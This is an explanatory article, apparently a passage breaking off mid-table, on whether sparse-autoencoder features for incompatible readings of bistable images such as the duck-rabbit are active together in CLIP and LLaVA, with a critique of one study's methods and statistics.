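# Can visual features for incompatible properties be active at the same time in multimodal models?

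## What it means for two incompatible features to be active together

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text and produces text in reply. It is the most common kind of multimodal model, a model that handles more than one type of input. The network represents the picture internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many recognisable properties of a picture leave a recurring pattern in those numbers. For example, one pattern grows strong when there is a bird in the picture, and another when something in it is red. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, and say it is active when it is present with some strength.

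No animal is both a duck and a rabbit, and no banana is both blue all over and yellow all over. But a neural network's features for incompatible properties don't have to exclude each other. A duck feature and a rabbit feature could both be strong at the same time, or one could suppress the other, and only measurement can show which happens.

The classic test picture is the duck-rabbit, which the psychologist Joseph Jastrow discussed in 1899. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a bistable image, a picture that supports incompatible readings, of which people typically report one at a time. A person who keeps looking may flip between duck and rabbit. The models in these experiments encode the picture once and then write a reply, so there is no flipping to observe. Whether both readings are present in the activations at the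 same time depends on where in the model one looks.

### How a picture reaches the language model

Many of the experiments use LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is old and small by current standards, but its weights are public and its design is about as simple as a multimodal model's can be. A small connecting piece joins an existing vision encoder to an existing language model.

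The vision encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. It represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token. It then updates these tokens through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), and in every layer each token can incorporate information from all the others. By the later layers, the token for a patch at the tip of the duck's bill also contains some information about the head around it. LLaVA-1.6 takes its tokens from the second-to-last layer, which Agate (2026) numbers as layer 22 in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*.

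Next, a connecting piece called the projector converts each patch token into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the projector was one matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z holds the patch tokens and H the resulting visual tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The number of vectors stays the same, so each visual token still belongs to one square of the picture.

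The language model, Vicuna, receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and it writes the reply one token at a time. The order matters more than it may seem. In a language model of this type a position can draw only on itself and on positions before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, point out what follows: since the picture comes first, the question cannot alter what the visual tokens hold, at any layer. "Is this a rabbit?" may change what the later positions take from the picture and what the model writes. It cannot make a rabbit feature appear on a patch. (The argument needs the picture to come first. The original LLaVA's training mixed both orders.)

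In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a visual token is tied to its own patch of the image, using 4,318 photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 had correctly named a small object. They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token, which removes whatever was specific to the picture, and asked the model for a new description. Replacing the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, removed the object from a third of the descriptions. Including a ring of neighbouring tokens, for an average of 33.4 in all, raised this to 72%. Replacing a comparable number of random tokens, or of the tokens that a gradient method rated most important, removed the object less often. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found, in three models, that naming and locating an object both rely on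 the tokens that overlap it. The information is therefore local, but the rise from a third to 72% suggests that some of it spills over the object's edge, so a token doesn't represent only its own patch.

### Features as directions, and the sparse autoencoder

In the simplest case, a feature is a single unit of the network, one position in the list of numbers that makes up a layer's activation x. Often, though, a single unit responds to more than one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for both mobile phones and rulers. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that concepts lie along combinations of units. This lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions, but the features overlap somewhat. On this view, a feature is a direction, given by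 a vector v with the same number of entries as x, and its activity is the dot product v·x.

Someone still has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the form that Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, two formulas define it:

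z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The input x is one activation, for instance a patch token with d numbers. The SAE subtracts a learned offset b and multiplies by the matrix W_enc, which yields n scores, one for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list of feature activities, z. To compute the reconstruction x̂, the SAE weights each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activity, sums the results and adds b back. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this procedure as choosing k of n vectors and approximating the input with their weighted sum.

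Agate's SAE for CLIP has n = 65,536 and k = 32, for tokens of 1,024 numbers, so at most 32 features can be active on each patch. Any features can fill those places, including both a duck feature and a rabbit feature. But the SAE sets the 33rd-ranked feature to exactly zero even if it nearly made the cutoff, so a zero in z is weaker evidence of a feature's absence than it looks. Other designs have no fixed limit. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, zero only the negative scores and add a training penalty that discourages activity in general. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, used this type inside LLaVA's language model and ended up with about five active features per token. With so few, two incompatible features are less likely to be active together, whatever the model itself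 is doing.

### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A feature can be active without affecting the model's answer. Veikherman and colleagues open with an example of a model answering "green" about a picture of a red traffic light. Either the activations never contained the red, or they did and the model failed to use it. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers use tools that read activations and tools that change them.

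A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, for example to separate ducks from rabbits. If it works on new pictures, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two and that a weighted sum can pick up. But the probe may have learned to detect water instead of ducks if all the ducks in the training pictures sit on ponds. The probe is also not part of the model, so its success does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Rajaram and colleagues recovered the category of a photograph from LLaVA's visual tokens about as well as classifiers on dedicated vision networks do, but they warn that probes often find directions with no causal role.

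The logit lens is another way to read activations, and it needs no training. A language model ends with a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from a middle layer to show which words score highest. Neo and colleagues applied it to visual tokens and found that these move, layer by layer, towards words for what is in the picture, although the model was not trained to do this. The lens has two limitations for studying rival features. First, the scores are usually converted into probabilities that add up to one, so "duck" and "rabbit" cannot both be near certain on the same patch and layer, even if the two features don't compete in the activation itself. Second, a feature may be present even when the lens doesn't show it. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) shows patches that the lens decodes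 as a comma or the word "in", but as "bench" or "refrigerator" once the researchers subtract a bias towards common text. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the lens often works badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the copied activation carries something that the rest of the model uses. Ablation is a cruder test that overwrites the activation with zeros or with an average, as Neo and colleagues did. Both tests can show that the model uses an activation, but only in ways that the output measure can detect. Rajaram and colleagues zeroed all of LLaVA's visual tokens at one layer after another and found almost no effect on the coherence of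 the descriptions after layer 12. Neo and colleagues instead blocked the flow of information and found that the model extracts an object's identity in the middle to late layers. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since a fluent description of the wrong animal would still count as coherent.

Steering also intervenes on the activations. It adds a chosen direction, x' = x + αv, and increases α until the output changes. Pach and colleagues do this through an SAE, by fixing one feature at a chosen value on every patch token and decoding the result. Stevens and colleagues add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the intended edit is the only difference. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output when its strength is set artificially. Removing the feature is a better test of whether it affects the output at its natural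 strength on an ordinary picture. When Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales, it described a picnic, so the original outdoor setting was still represented alongside the added concept. They also steered with the directions that the logit lens reads, which are the output matrix's vectors for class names. These worked no better than random directions, so a direction that is useful for reading a concept from the activations may be useless for steering.

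Models often seem to answer wrongly even when their visual tokens contain the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues looked at wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape in two models, and measured how often the visual tokens had contained the correct property. For each token in the object's region, they computed the share of rival words that the logit lens ranked below the correct word, then gave these scores, summarised by layer, to a small classifier. The classifier found evidence of the correct property in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Because a classifier can detect evidence that isn't there, they also made the object harder to see and checked how often the classifier then found no evidence, which gave them lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds assume that the classifier finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing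 as it does on the degraded images.

The measure is relative, which limits what it can show about rival features. A high score for red means that red outranks green on those tokens, but green may still be well above its usual level. The result is strong evidence that models often fail to use the correct information, but it doesn't show whether a feature for the wrong answer was also active.

### Four kinds of conflict

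Experiments on "conflicting" features use very different pictures, and the conflict is not always of the same sort.

In the duck-rabbit, the same region of ink can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The drawing contains evidence for both, and neither reading is a mistake. Takatsuki and colleagues call this intrinsic ambiguity. The duck-rabbit is a rather strict case of incompatibility, even among bistable images. In a figure-ground picture, one animal is the shape and the other is the space around it, so it is easier to take the picture as showing both animals, and then the readings no longer exclude each other.

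In a photograph of a blue banana, the banana's colour is unambiguous. If features for blue and yellow are both active, the blue feature reflects the image and the yellow one reflects an expectation about bananas that the model learned in training. It then matters a good deal whether the yellow feature is active in the vision encoder or only in the language model.

When the word RED is printed in green ink, the ink is green and the letters spell "red", so the picture contains no contradiction. A conflict arises only if the model uses the same features for the meaning of the word and the colour of the ink, so that a general "red" feature responds to the spelling while a "green" feature responds to the ink. Whether a given model does this has to be tested.

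Features for red and green should both be active when a scene shows a red square beside a green circle. The two colours don't conflict, and a model would be making an error if one feature suppressed the other. The difficulty is binding, which means representing which colour belongs to which shape. Takatsuki and colleagues use the same kind of scene, a duck and a rabbit side by side in matching style, as a control for the duck-rabbit. Any measure meant to detect two readings of one animal must give a different result on this picture, which shows two animals.

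### The same patch or the same picture

Some measures of joint activation cannot pass that test. Take a picture of only four patches and suppose that an SAE gives these activities:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Mean over the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck feature | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rabbit feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

Both means are above zero, so both features are active in the picture, but no patch has both. If the rabbit's values were moved to the left, to read 3, 1, 0, 0, the means would still be 0.75 and 1.0, but patches 1 and 2 would each have both features. Averaging hides this difference, and it would also hide the difference between an ambiguous drawing and a photograph with a duck on the left and a rabbit on the right. Agate uses averages of this kind, so when both sets of features are active on all twelve of its duck-rabbit pictures, this shows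 joint activation in the same image but not whether any single patch has both.

Averaging over patches can also hide joint activation. If a duck feature and a rabbit feature both have an activation of 2 on the same patch of a 576-patch image and 0 on every other patch, each has a mean activation of about 0.0035, which may well fall below the threshold for counting a feature as active.

Patch-level measurement is more exact, but it cannot show on its own whether two features represent incompatible properties of the same thing. The duck-rabbit is one figure spread over many patches, with the duck's bill on one side and the rabbit's mouth on the other. Duck features active on the left and rabbit features active on the right would be two incompatible readings of that figure, even though no patch had both. Conversely, two features active on one patch may mean only that information has leaked in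 from a neighbouring patch, since patch tokens exchange information throughout the encoder. Interpreting a map of feature activity therefore also requires knowing which object in the picture each patch belongs to.

The same four patches can illustrate the difference between a feature being active, being used and showing up in the caption. Suppose the model's caption is "a duck" and the rabbit feature is active on patches 3 and 4. If removing the feature there leaves the output probabilities unchanged, it was active but unused, at least for this question. If removing it instead lowers the probability of "rabbit" as the next word from 0.3 to 0.02, the feature was used, even though the caption is "a duck" both times. A caption is only one of many word sequences the model could have produced, so it is a poor guide to which features were active inside the model.

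Agate labels a picture "superposition" when both sets of features exceed their thresholds on it. In the rest of the field, superposition means the storage arrangement that Pach and colleagues describe, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Either can occur without the other. A layer could keep duck and rabbit on completely separate directions and still have both active on one drawing, or it could pack thousands of features into overlapping directions and have only one active. "Joint activation" is a plainer name for what Agate measures.

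Storing features in overlapping directions can make two features look active together when only one is. Suppose the duck and rabbit directions each have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2. A token that contains only a rabbit at strength 3 will still give a reading of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 along the duck direction. A plain dot product, v·x, would therefore show the duck feature as weakly active, whereas a well-trained SAE should attribute the whole vector to the rabbit feature.

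## Both readings of an ambiguous picture in CLIP's features

Agate's study is the most direct test so far of whether a vision encoder represents both readings of an ambiguous picture. Agate took pictures that people can see in two ways and looked for SAE features that go with each reading. Both sets of features were active on 50 of the 69 pictures (72%). The strength of this evidence depends on how Agate chose the features and how much activity a set needed to count as active.

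### Choosing fifteen features for each reading

Agate trained the SAE on layer 22 of CLIP, which supplies LLaVA-1.6's patch tokens, so the information in the SAE's features is also available to the language model. The SAE's reconstruction explains 93% of the variance in the activations on held-out data, and the analysis misses anything in the remaining 7%.

The SAE's 65,536 features come without labels. To find those that respond to ducks, Agate needed control pictures that show a duck and could not pass for a rabbit, and the same the other way round. The study covers six groups of ambiguous pictures, each with its own pair of readings:

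- duck-rabbit drawings
- the Necker cube, a wireframe cube that can be seen from above or from below
- the drawing of a woman who looks either young or old
- landscapes in which the trees also form a face
- the face-vase picture, which shows two profiles or the vase between them
- Schroeder stairs, a staircase that seems to go up or down

Unambiguous pictures of cubes and stairs are harder to get than those of ducks, because the image generator SDXL tends to produce cubes and stairs that are themselves ambiguous. For the cube, Agate added computer renderings of solid cubes with clear lighting. For the stairs, only eight usable controls remained for the descending reading.

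Agate then scored every feature on how well it separates the two sets of controls, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the feature is more active on a randomly chosen duck control than on a randomly chosen rabbit control, counting a tie as half. A feature that is always more active on ducks scores 1, one that is always more active on rabbits scores 0, and one unrelated to the difference scores about 0.5.

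In practice one computes it from ranks. Sort all the control pictures by the feature's activity, give the lowest rank 1, and add up the ranks of the duck pictures to get R. With n_A ducks and n_B rabbits,

AUROC = (R − n_A(n_A + 1)/2) / (n_A · n_B)

Agate used a leave-one-out version, which repeats the calculation with a different control picture left out each time, so that no single picture can decide a feature's score. A feature also had to have a mean activity above 0.005 on the controls it was supposed to match, and to separate those controls from unrelated pictures in CC3M, a large collection of captioned images from the web. This last requirement removes features that respond more to ducks than to rabbits but also respond to many unrelated pictures. Fifteen features per reading passed in each group, and these two sets of fifteen are the group's feature pools.

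The pools separate the controls almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997 in every group on both comparisons. Picking the best fifteen of 65,536 features would inevitably produce some of this separation by chance. Suppose a group had eight controls for each reading. A feature that varied at random would have a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all eight controls for a given reading above all eight for the other, so about five of the 65,536 features would separate them perfectly by luck. The true number is probably smaller, because real SAE features are mostly zero rather than random and Agate's filters would remove many false detectors. Still, the chance of such lucky matches is a reason to distrust the stairs results in particular, and Agate also calls the evidence for individual features in that group thinner.

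As with a linear probe, a pool that separates the controls may have picked up something other than the animals, such as fur, feathers or ponds. This is a limited problem for the duck-rabbit. The drawing has no pond, so a pond feature would stay inactive and make joint activation harder to find. Texture is a bigger problem because a fur feature could respond to short pen strokes.

### Thousands of features that detected nothing

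An earlier version of this selection mishandled ties, which could easily have reversed the study's conclusion. An SAE feature is zero on most pictures, so most pictures in a ranking by one feature's activity are tied at zero.

If a feature is inactive on three duck controls and three rabbit controls, all six pictures tie, so each should get the average rank, 3.5. The ducks' ranks then add up to 10.5, and the AUROC is (10.5 − 6)/9 = 0.5, the correct score for a feature that doesn't distinguish ducks from rabbits. Agate's first program instead ranked tied pictures by their position in the data. The ducks came first, so they got ranks 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and the AUROC became 0, the score of a perfect rabbit detector.

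The program therefore found 9,848 candidate rabbit features and 208 candidate duck features. In each of the other five groups, the reading that came second in the data had between 9,551 and 14,636 candidates, 46 to 79 times as many as the first. The features in the pools for the second reading were almost inactive on the pictures they supposedly detected, and in every group they came from the same narrow range of the SAE's numbering.

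The problem produced no error message, and the scores looked excellent. According to Agate, checking by hand the pictures that activate each feature most exposes it. Had it gone unnoticed, the rabbit pool would have consisted of features that hardly ever fire. A duck-rabbit drawing would then have activated only the duck pool, which would have looked just like one reading shutting out the other.

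A one-line change fixes this by setting the ranking function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, to give tied values the average of the ranks they span. After this change, the numbers of candidates for the two readings evened out, and the surviving features were clearly active on their own controls.

The original sorting function comes from NumPy, another Python library, whose documentation guarantees that tied items keep their original order only if the user asks for it. Agate's explanation of the bug is slightly wrong in saying that the function always keeps that order. The lopsided counts suggest that ties mostly did keep their order in Agate's run. With another NumPy version or data type they might not, and the false features could then be spread over both readings, which would be harder to notice than a ratio of 47 to 1.

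### How often a plain picture would count as both

Of the 83 ambiguous pictures in the study, 69 belong to groups with a usable pool for each reading. With the pools already fixed, Agate averaged each pool's activity over the patches of each picture and compared the average with that pool's threshold. This sorts the pictures into four classes: both pools above their thresholds, only the first, only the second, or neither.

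The duck pool's threshold is its median activity on the rabbit controls, and the rabbit pool's threshold is its median activity on the duck controls. The aim is to detect duck features that are more active on a duck-rabbit than they typically are on a rabbit, but about half of the rabbit controls will also exceed this threshold. For example, if the duck pool's activity on six plain photographs of rabbits is 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, the median is 0.03 and three of the photographs exceed it. The rabbit pool is strongly active on all six, so those three would be classed as "both", although nobody could see a duck in them.

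So up to half of all one-sided pictures would count as showing joint activation. The share could be lower if many controls tie at the median, for instance because the duck pool is at zero for most rabbit pictures. Classifying the controls would give the true rate. Without it, 50% is the cautious baseline for judging the headline result of 72%.

The table compares each group with this baseline. The counts are Agate's. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the probability of getting at least that many pictures in the class "both" if each picture had an independent 50% chance of being in that class.

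| Group | Both pools active | Share | Probability at a 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 93% | 0.0009 |
| Young-old woman | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.035 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 67% | 0.15 |
| Face-vase | 7 of 16 | 44% | 0.77 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| All groups | 50 of 69 | 72% | below 0.001 |

The duck-rabbit and Necker cube groups stand out. Together they account for 25 of the 50 pictures in the class "both", where the baseline would give 13. The other four groups account for the remaining 25, but out of 43 pictures, where the baseline would give 21.5. Under the baseline, the probability of 25 or more is about 0.18, so those four groups together look much like ordinary one-sided pictures.

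The young-old woman falls in between. Seven of eight pictures is a high share, but with six groups, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one would do that well by luck. On the remaining picture, only the pool for the old woman passed its threshold.

Whether the result for the hidden faces is impressive depends on the baseline. If only 30% of one-sided pictures landed in the class "both", the probability of getting ten or more out of fifteen would be about 0.004. With a baseline of 50%, the same count is unremarkable.

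The low counts also don't show that the readings exclude each other. If vase features suppressed face features, the face-vase pictures should fall in the class "both" clearly less often than one-sided pictures do. At the 50% baseline, the probability of seven or fewer out of sixteen is 0.40, and the probability of one or none out of four is 0.31. The groups are too small, and their counts too close to the baseline, to support a conclusion in either direction.

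Agate found features for both readings active together less often on the face-vase pictures than on the duck-rabbit. This is still odd, because the two readings of a figure-ground picture don't strictly exclude each other, so one would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that the vase in these pictures is often just a blank area with a vase's outline, and features chosen on pictures of actual vases may respond weakly to it. In Agate's selection of top-scoring pictures, the face features respond strongly to both the classic face-vase drawing and plain profiles, while the vase features respond to plain vases.

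### Photographs as controls, drawings as tests

The probability of 0.0002 for the duck-rabbit depends on the doubtful assumptions that the twelve pictures are independent and that 50% is the right baseline for them.

The twelve duck-rabbits are not independent tests, because they all rely on a beak that doubles as a pair of ears, and some published versions differ little from one another. If CLIP treated them all alike, the twelve results would count as roughly one, and a single success would occur by chance half the time. The pictures do vary, so together they presumably count as more than one test but fewer than twelve. The table's figure is therefore a lower limit on the probability of getting these results by chance.

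A more serious problem with the baseline is that the ambiguous pictures can differ from the controls in style as well as ambiguity. For subjects such as ducks and rabbits, the controls are photographs, while the classic duck-rabbit is a line drawing. The 50% figure describes how the pools behave on the controls and may not hold for line drawings. Almost any drawing of an animal might weakly activate both pools, because the outlines are simple and give the encoder little other information. If a drawing of a plain duck had a 90% chance of being classed as "both", a result of twelve out of twelve would have a probability of 0.28 even if the duck-rabbit's ambiguity had no effect. Style could also have the opposite effect, as it may have done with the vases.

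The Necker cube has a version of the same problem. Some of its controls show solid cubes with explicit lighting, so features that distinguish a cube seen from above from one seen from below may be responding to which faces are bright and which are dark. A wireframe cube has no shaded faces. Both pools were active on 13 of 14 wireframe pictures, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what the features respond to when there is no shading.

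Testing drawings of plain ducks and plain rabbits in the style of the ambiguous ones would distinguish between the two explanations. Takatsuki and colleagues made one such duck-only and one such rabbit-only picture for each of their ambiguous stimuli. These stimuli were the classic drawing and 50 pictures that look like a duck or a rabbit depending on their orientation, which they generated partly because a model may have seen the famous drawings in training. They did not use any of these pictures to examine SAE features in CLIP. If the plain drawings fell into the one-sided classes under Agate's pools and the ambiguous ones fell into the class "both", the case for joint activation on the duck-rabbit would be much stronger. If the plain drawings also came out as "both", the twelve-out-of-twelve result would be an effect of style.

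### Averages over 576 patches

Even with a perfect threshold, Agate's averages would only show that the two pools of fifteen features were both active somewhere in the same image. The SAE's limit of 32 active features per patch does little to prevent that. If no two patches shared a feature, an image of 576 patches could activate 576 × 32 = 18,432 different features, more than a quarter of those in the SAE. The actual number must be far lower, because real patches share many features.

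The number of patches can also be much larger. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (Shin, Lim and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) can process a picture as up to five views of 576 tokens each, or 2,880 tokens in all. An average over all five views would cover 92,160 places, which is more than the number of features in the SAE.

On individual patches, the limit of 32 active features may make Agate's method miss joint activation, even though the method overcounts it on whole pictures. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a smaller version of CLIP. In the SAEs that had only a penalty on activity, rather than a fixed number of active features, between 300 and 700 features were active on a typical patch, with more in the centre of the image than at its edges. They found only about 20 to 50 per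 token in similar SAEs on the language model GPT-2. These numbers depend on the strength of the penalty and on the model, so they don't carry over directly to Agate's SAE. But they suggest that 32 features may be few for an image patch, so a weak rabbit feature could often miss the cutoff.

Agate's SAE already produces activities for each patch, so mapping where the two pools are active would need no further training. On a duck-rabbit, the most interesting patches are on the part that can be seen as either a beak or ears. If both pools were active there, and duck features were inactive on the ears of a plain rabbit drawn in the same style, that would be close to the kind of evidence needed to answer the question.

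The four classes also leave out how strong the activity is. A rabbit pool counts the same whether its activity barely exceeds its median on duck photographs or matches its activity on a real rabbit. In Agate's examples, plain ducks activate the duck features most and plain rabbits activate the rabbit features most, so the ambiguous drawings apparently activate these features less. Dividing a pool's activity on each drawing by its average on the matching controls would show how much less. A drawing with a ratio of 0.5 for both pools could fall into the same class as one with 0.9 for the duck and 0.05 for the rabbit. But LLaVA's captions for these drawings settle on one animal by default. Unequal ratios like 0.9 and 0.05 in the vision encoder would partly explain that choice, whereas equal ratios would place it after the encoder, as Agate does.

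### One encoder and one set of features

All the counts come from one vision encoder and one SAE, but several models share that encoder. The five LLaVA models that Takatsuki and colleagues study all use the same type of CLIP encoder, although their language models differ. For multimodal models with other encoders, the result is at most a reason to look for the same effect.

Relying on a single SAE is riskier, because another one trained on the same activations could learn different features. Repeating the procedure with a few independently trained SAEs would show whether the twelve-out-of-twelve result reflects CLIP itself or only the directions one SAE learned.

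The paper also reports no permuted baseline, which would have addressed several of these doubts. To build one, a researcher would shuffle the labels "duck" and "rabbit" among the control pictures, select fifteen features per label and set the thresholds as before, then count how many ambiguous pictures are classed as "both". Repeating this a thousand times would give the range of counts that the procedure produces when the pools have no real connection with the two readings. The filters would have to be looser, since shuffled labels would rarely yield features with an AUROC near 1.

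A simpler check would swap the groups and test the pools for the young and the old woman on the duck-rabbit drawings. Neither pool should be active on a duck-rabbit, so if both pass their thresholds on most of the twelve drawings, the thresholds are too low for drawings in general. This check needs only the pictures and pools that Agate already has.

Until someone runs such checks, the duck-rabbit result suggests, but does not establish, that CLIP activates features for both animals somewhere in the same image. The Necker cube result also suggests that features for both readings are active, but it is less certain what those features detect. Agate's counts for hidden faces, face-vase pictures and stairs are compatible with CLIP representing only one reading of each picture.

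## What the model says about the picture, and whether steering changes it

Even if CLIP activates features for both animals on a duck-rabbit, multimodal models usually mention only one when they describe the drawing. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, on 29 bistable pictures. Every model that wrote a description of the duck-rabbit favoured the duck.

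A few descriptions of other pictures named both readings, but both things are arguably in those pictures, so the descriptions don't show a model reporting two incompatible readings. One model described a picture as "a crow and a bear in a circle", and that picture resembles a yin-yang symbol with an animal in each half. The same model described another picture as "a lion and a tree", and in that one the space around the tree forms the animals' faces.

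### Scoring the words for a reading

Panagopoulou and colleagues also gave each model a pair of labels for every picture, such as "a vase" and "two faces", and computed how likely the model was to continue "A photo of" with each. If the two labels have log-likelihoods a and b, the first label's score is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). For example, if the vase has a log-likelihood of −4.5 and the faces −7.8, the vase scores about 96%. The two scores always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether the model assigned a high likelihood to both labels or to neither.

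Most models clearly favoured one reading of most pictures, but the scores of LLaVA-1.5-13b and the two Idefics models were more balanced. The scores depended heavily on the words used as labels. The table shows averages over all twelve models, first with the original labels and then with synonyms for both readings.

| Picture | Reading scored | Original labels | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-vase | Two faces | 64% | 69% |
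| Necker cube | Cube seen from above | 62% | 54% |
| Duck-rabbit | Duck | 61% | 81% |
| Young-old woman | Young woman | 51% | 78% |
| Grimace-beggar | Grimacing face | 26% | 94% |

Synonyms changed the score by 20 points for the duck and 27 for the young woman. These changes are too large to call mild, although the paper describes the effect as generally mild apart from the grimace-beggar. For the grimace-beggar, Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest that models were unlikely to write "panhandler", the rare word that replaced "beggar". If so, the score depends on how common a reading's name is as well as how well the reading fits the picture. They also tried seven ways of opening the sentence, which changed the averages by only a few points but changed some individual models' scores a lot.

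Changing the picture's brightness, tint or resolution had little effect on most models' preferences, though rotating it had more. At full strength, the brightness and tint changes turn the whole picture into a single colour. Most models still showed similar preferences, so at least part of the preference can't come from the drawing.

Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to the language model, and three versions of BLIP-2 allow a fairly clean comparison. They list the same type of vision encoder for all three, but two versions have a language model from the OPT family and one has Flan-T5. The preferences of the two OPT versions correlate at 0.89, but they correlate with those of the Flan-T5 version at only 0.52 and 0.41. InstructBLIP, which also has Flan-T5, correlates at 0.96 with the Flan-T5 version of BLIP-2. Models with the same language model thus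 agreed much more closely than models that shared only an encoder. Some of that agreement may again come from the wording of the labels, since two copies of Flan-T5 will assign low probability to the same labels whatever the picture shows.

The paper's other argument for the same conclusion is weaker. It is that three of the models prefer the opposite readings to CLIP, even though they use CLIP to encode pictures. But the preferences of one of the three, mPLUG-Owl, correlate positively with CLIP's (0.35), and the other two use a different encoder, EVA-CLIP. The paper also reports identical preferences for three versions of CLIP that differ in training data or patch size. Separately trained networks would probably not match exactly, so an error in the comparison seems more likely.

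### Forty captions for each picture

Agate reused all 29 of these pictures and added 53 from a newer collection, AmbiBench, and one rendered Necker cube. LLaVA-1.6 wrote 40 captions for each picture, 3,320 in all, in response to the neutral prompts "What is in this image?" and "Describe this image". A language model, Qwen3-8B, then sorted the captions by which reading of the picture, if any, they named. Agate checked 30 captions by hand in each phase of the study and agreed with Qwen3-8B's labels on at least 95% of them.

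Agate measured how one-sided the captions were by taking the difference between the shares that named each reading. If 34 of 40 captions name the duck, two name the rabbit and four name neither, the difference is 0.8. For 38 of the 83 pictures, the difference was above 0.5 and fewer than a fifth of the captions named neither reading, so LLaVA has a clear default for those pictures.

On ten pictures, at least 95% of the captions named neither reading. For example, LLaVA described the Necker cube as "a wireframe drawing of a cube", without mentioning whether it is seen from above or below. (The remaining 35 pictures fall in between.) Agate asked about these ten pictures again with a forced choice, "Is this an X or a Y?", and LLaVA chose a reading for every one. On seven of them, including Schroeder stairs, the spinning dancer and four versions of the young-old woman, at least 70% of the answers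 gave the same reading. On the three Necker cubes, the answers split almost evenly.

Agate compares the two prompts to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing a picture and seeing it *as* something, but doesn't claim that LLaVA has any such experience. The more testable claim is that LLaVA already had information about the readings and didn't express it under the neutral prompt. The forced choice can't establish this, because a model with no information about which way a cube faces would still have to answer, and would plausibly split its answers evenly, as LLaVA did. A lopsided split could come from a bias toward one of the two words, or toward whichever option comes first. Asking the question with the options in both orders, and asking it about a blank picture, would show how much of the choice depends on the drawing.

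The neutral captions are also ambiguous evidence. "A wireframe drawing of a cube" is a good description, and few people asked what is in the picture would add the direction of view. Leaving the direction out of the caption therefore doesn't show that the model didn't represent one direction over the other.

### Adding rabbit to a duck-rabbit

To test whether the encoder's features influence the caption, Agate steered them. The steering vector for the rabbit is the average of the SAE directions d₁ to d₁₅ of the fifteen features in the rabbit pool:

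v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₅)/15

Agate added α times this vector to the patch tokens at layer 22, at six strengths doubling from α = 0.5 to α = 16. LLaVA then wrote one caption per picture at each strength.

Strong steering can turn a model's output into nonsense, so Agate accepted a steering strength only if the perplexity of the steered captions was at most 1.2 times that of the unsteered ones. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities of a text's tokens, so this limit allows that mean to fall by up to about 17%.

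Agate steered the model only on pictures where both feature pools had passed their thresholds, and only in three of the six groups. The table shows how many captions name the reading Agate steered towards, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Pictures and direction | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 duck-rabbits, towards duck | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
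| 12 duck-rabbits, towards rabbit | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
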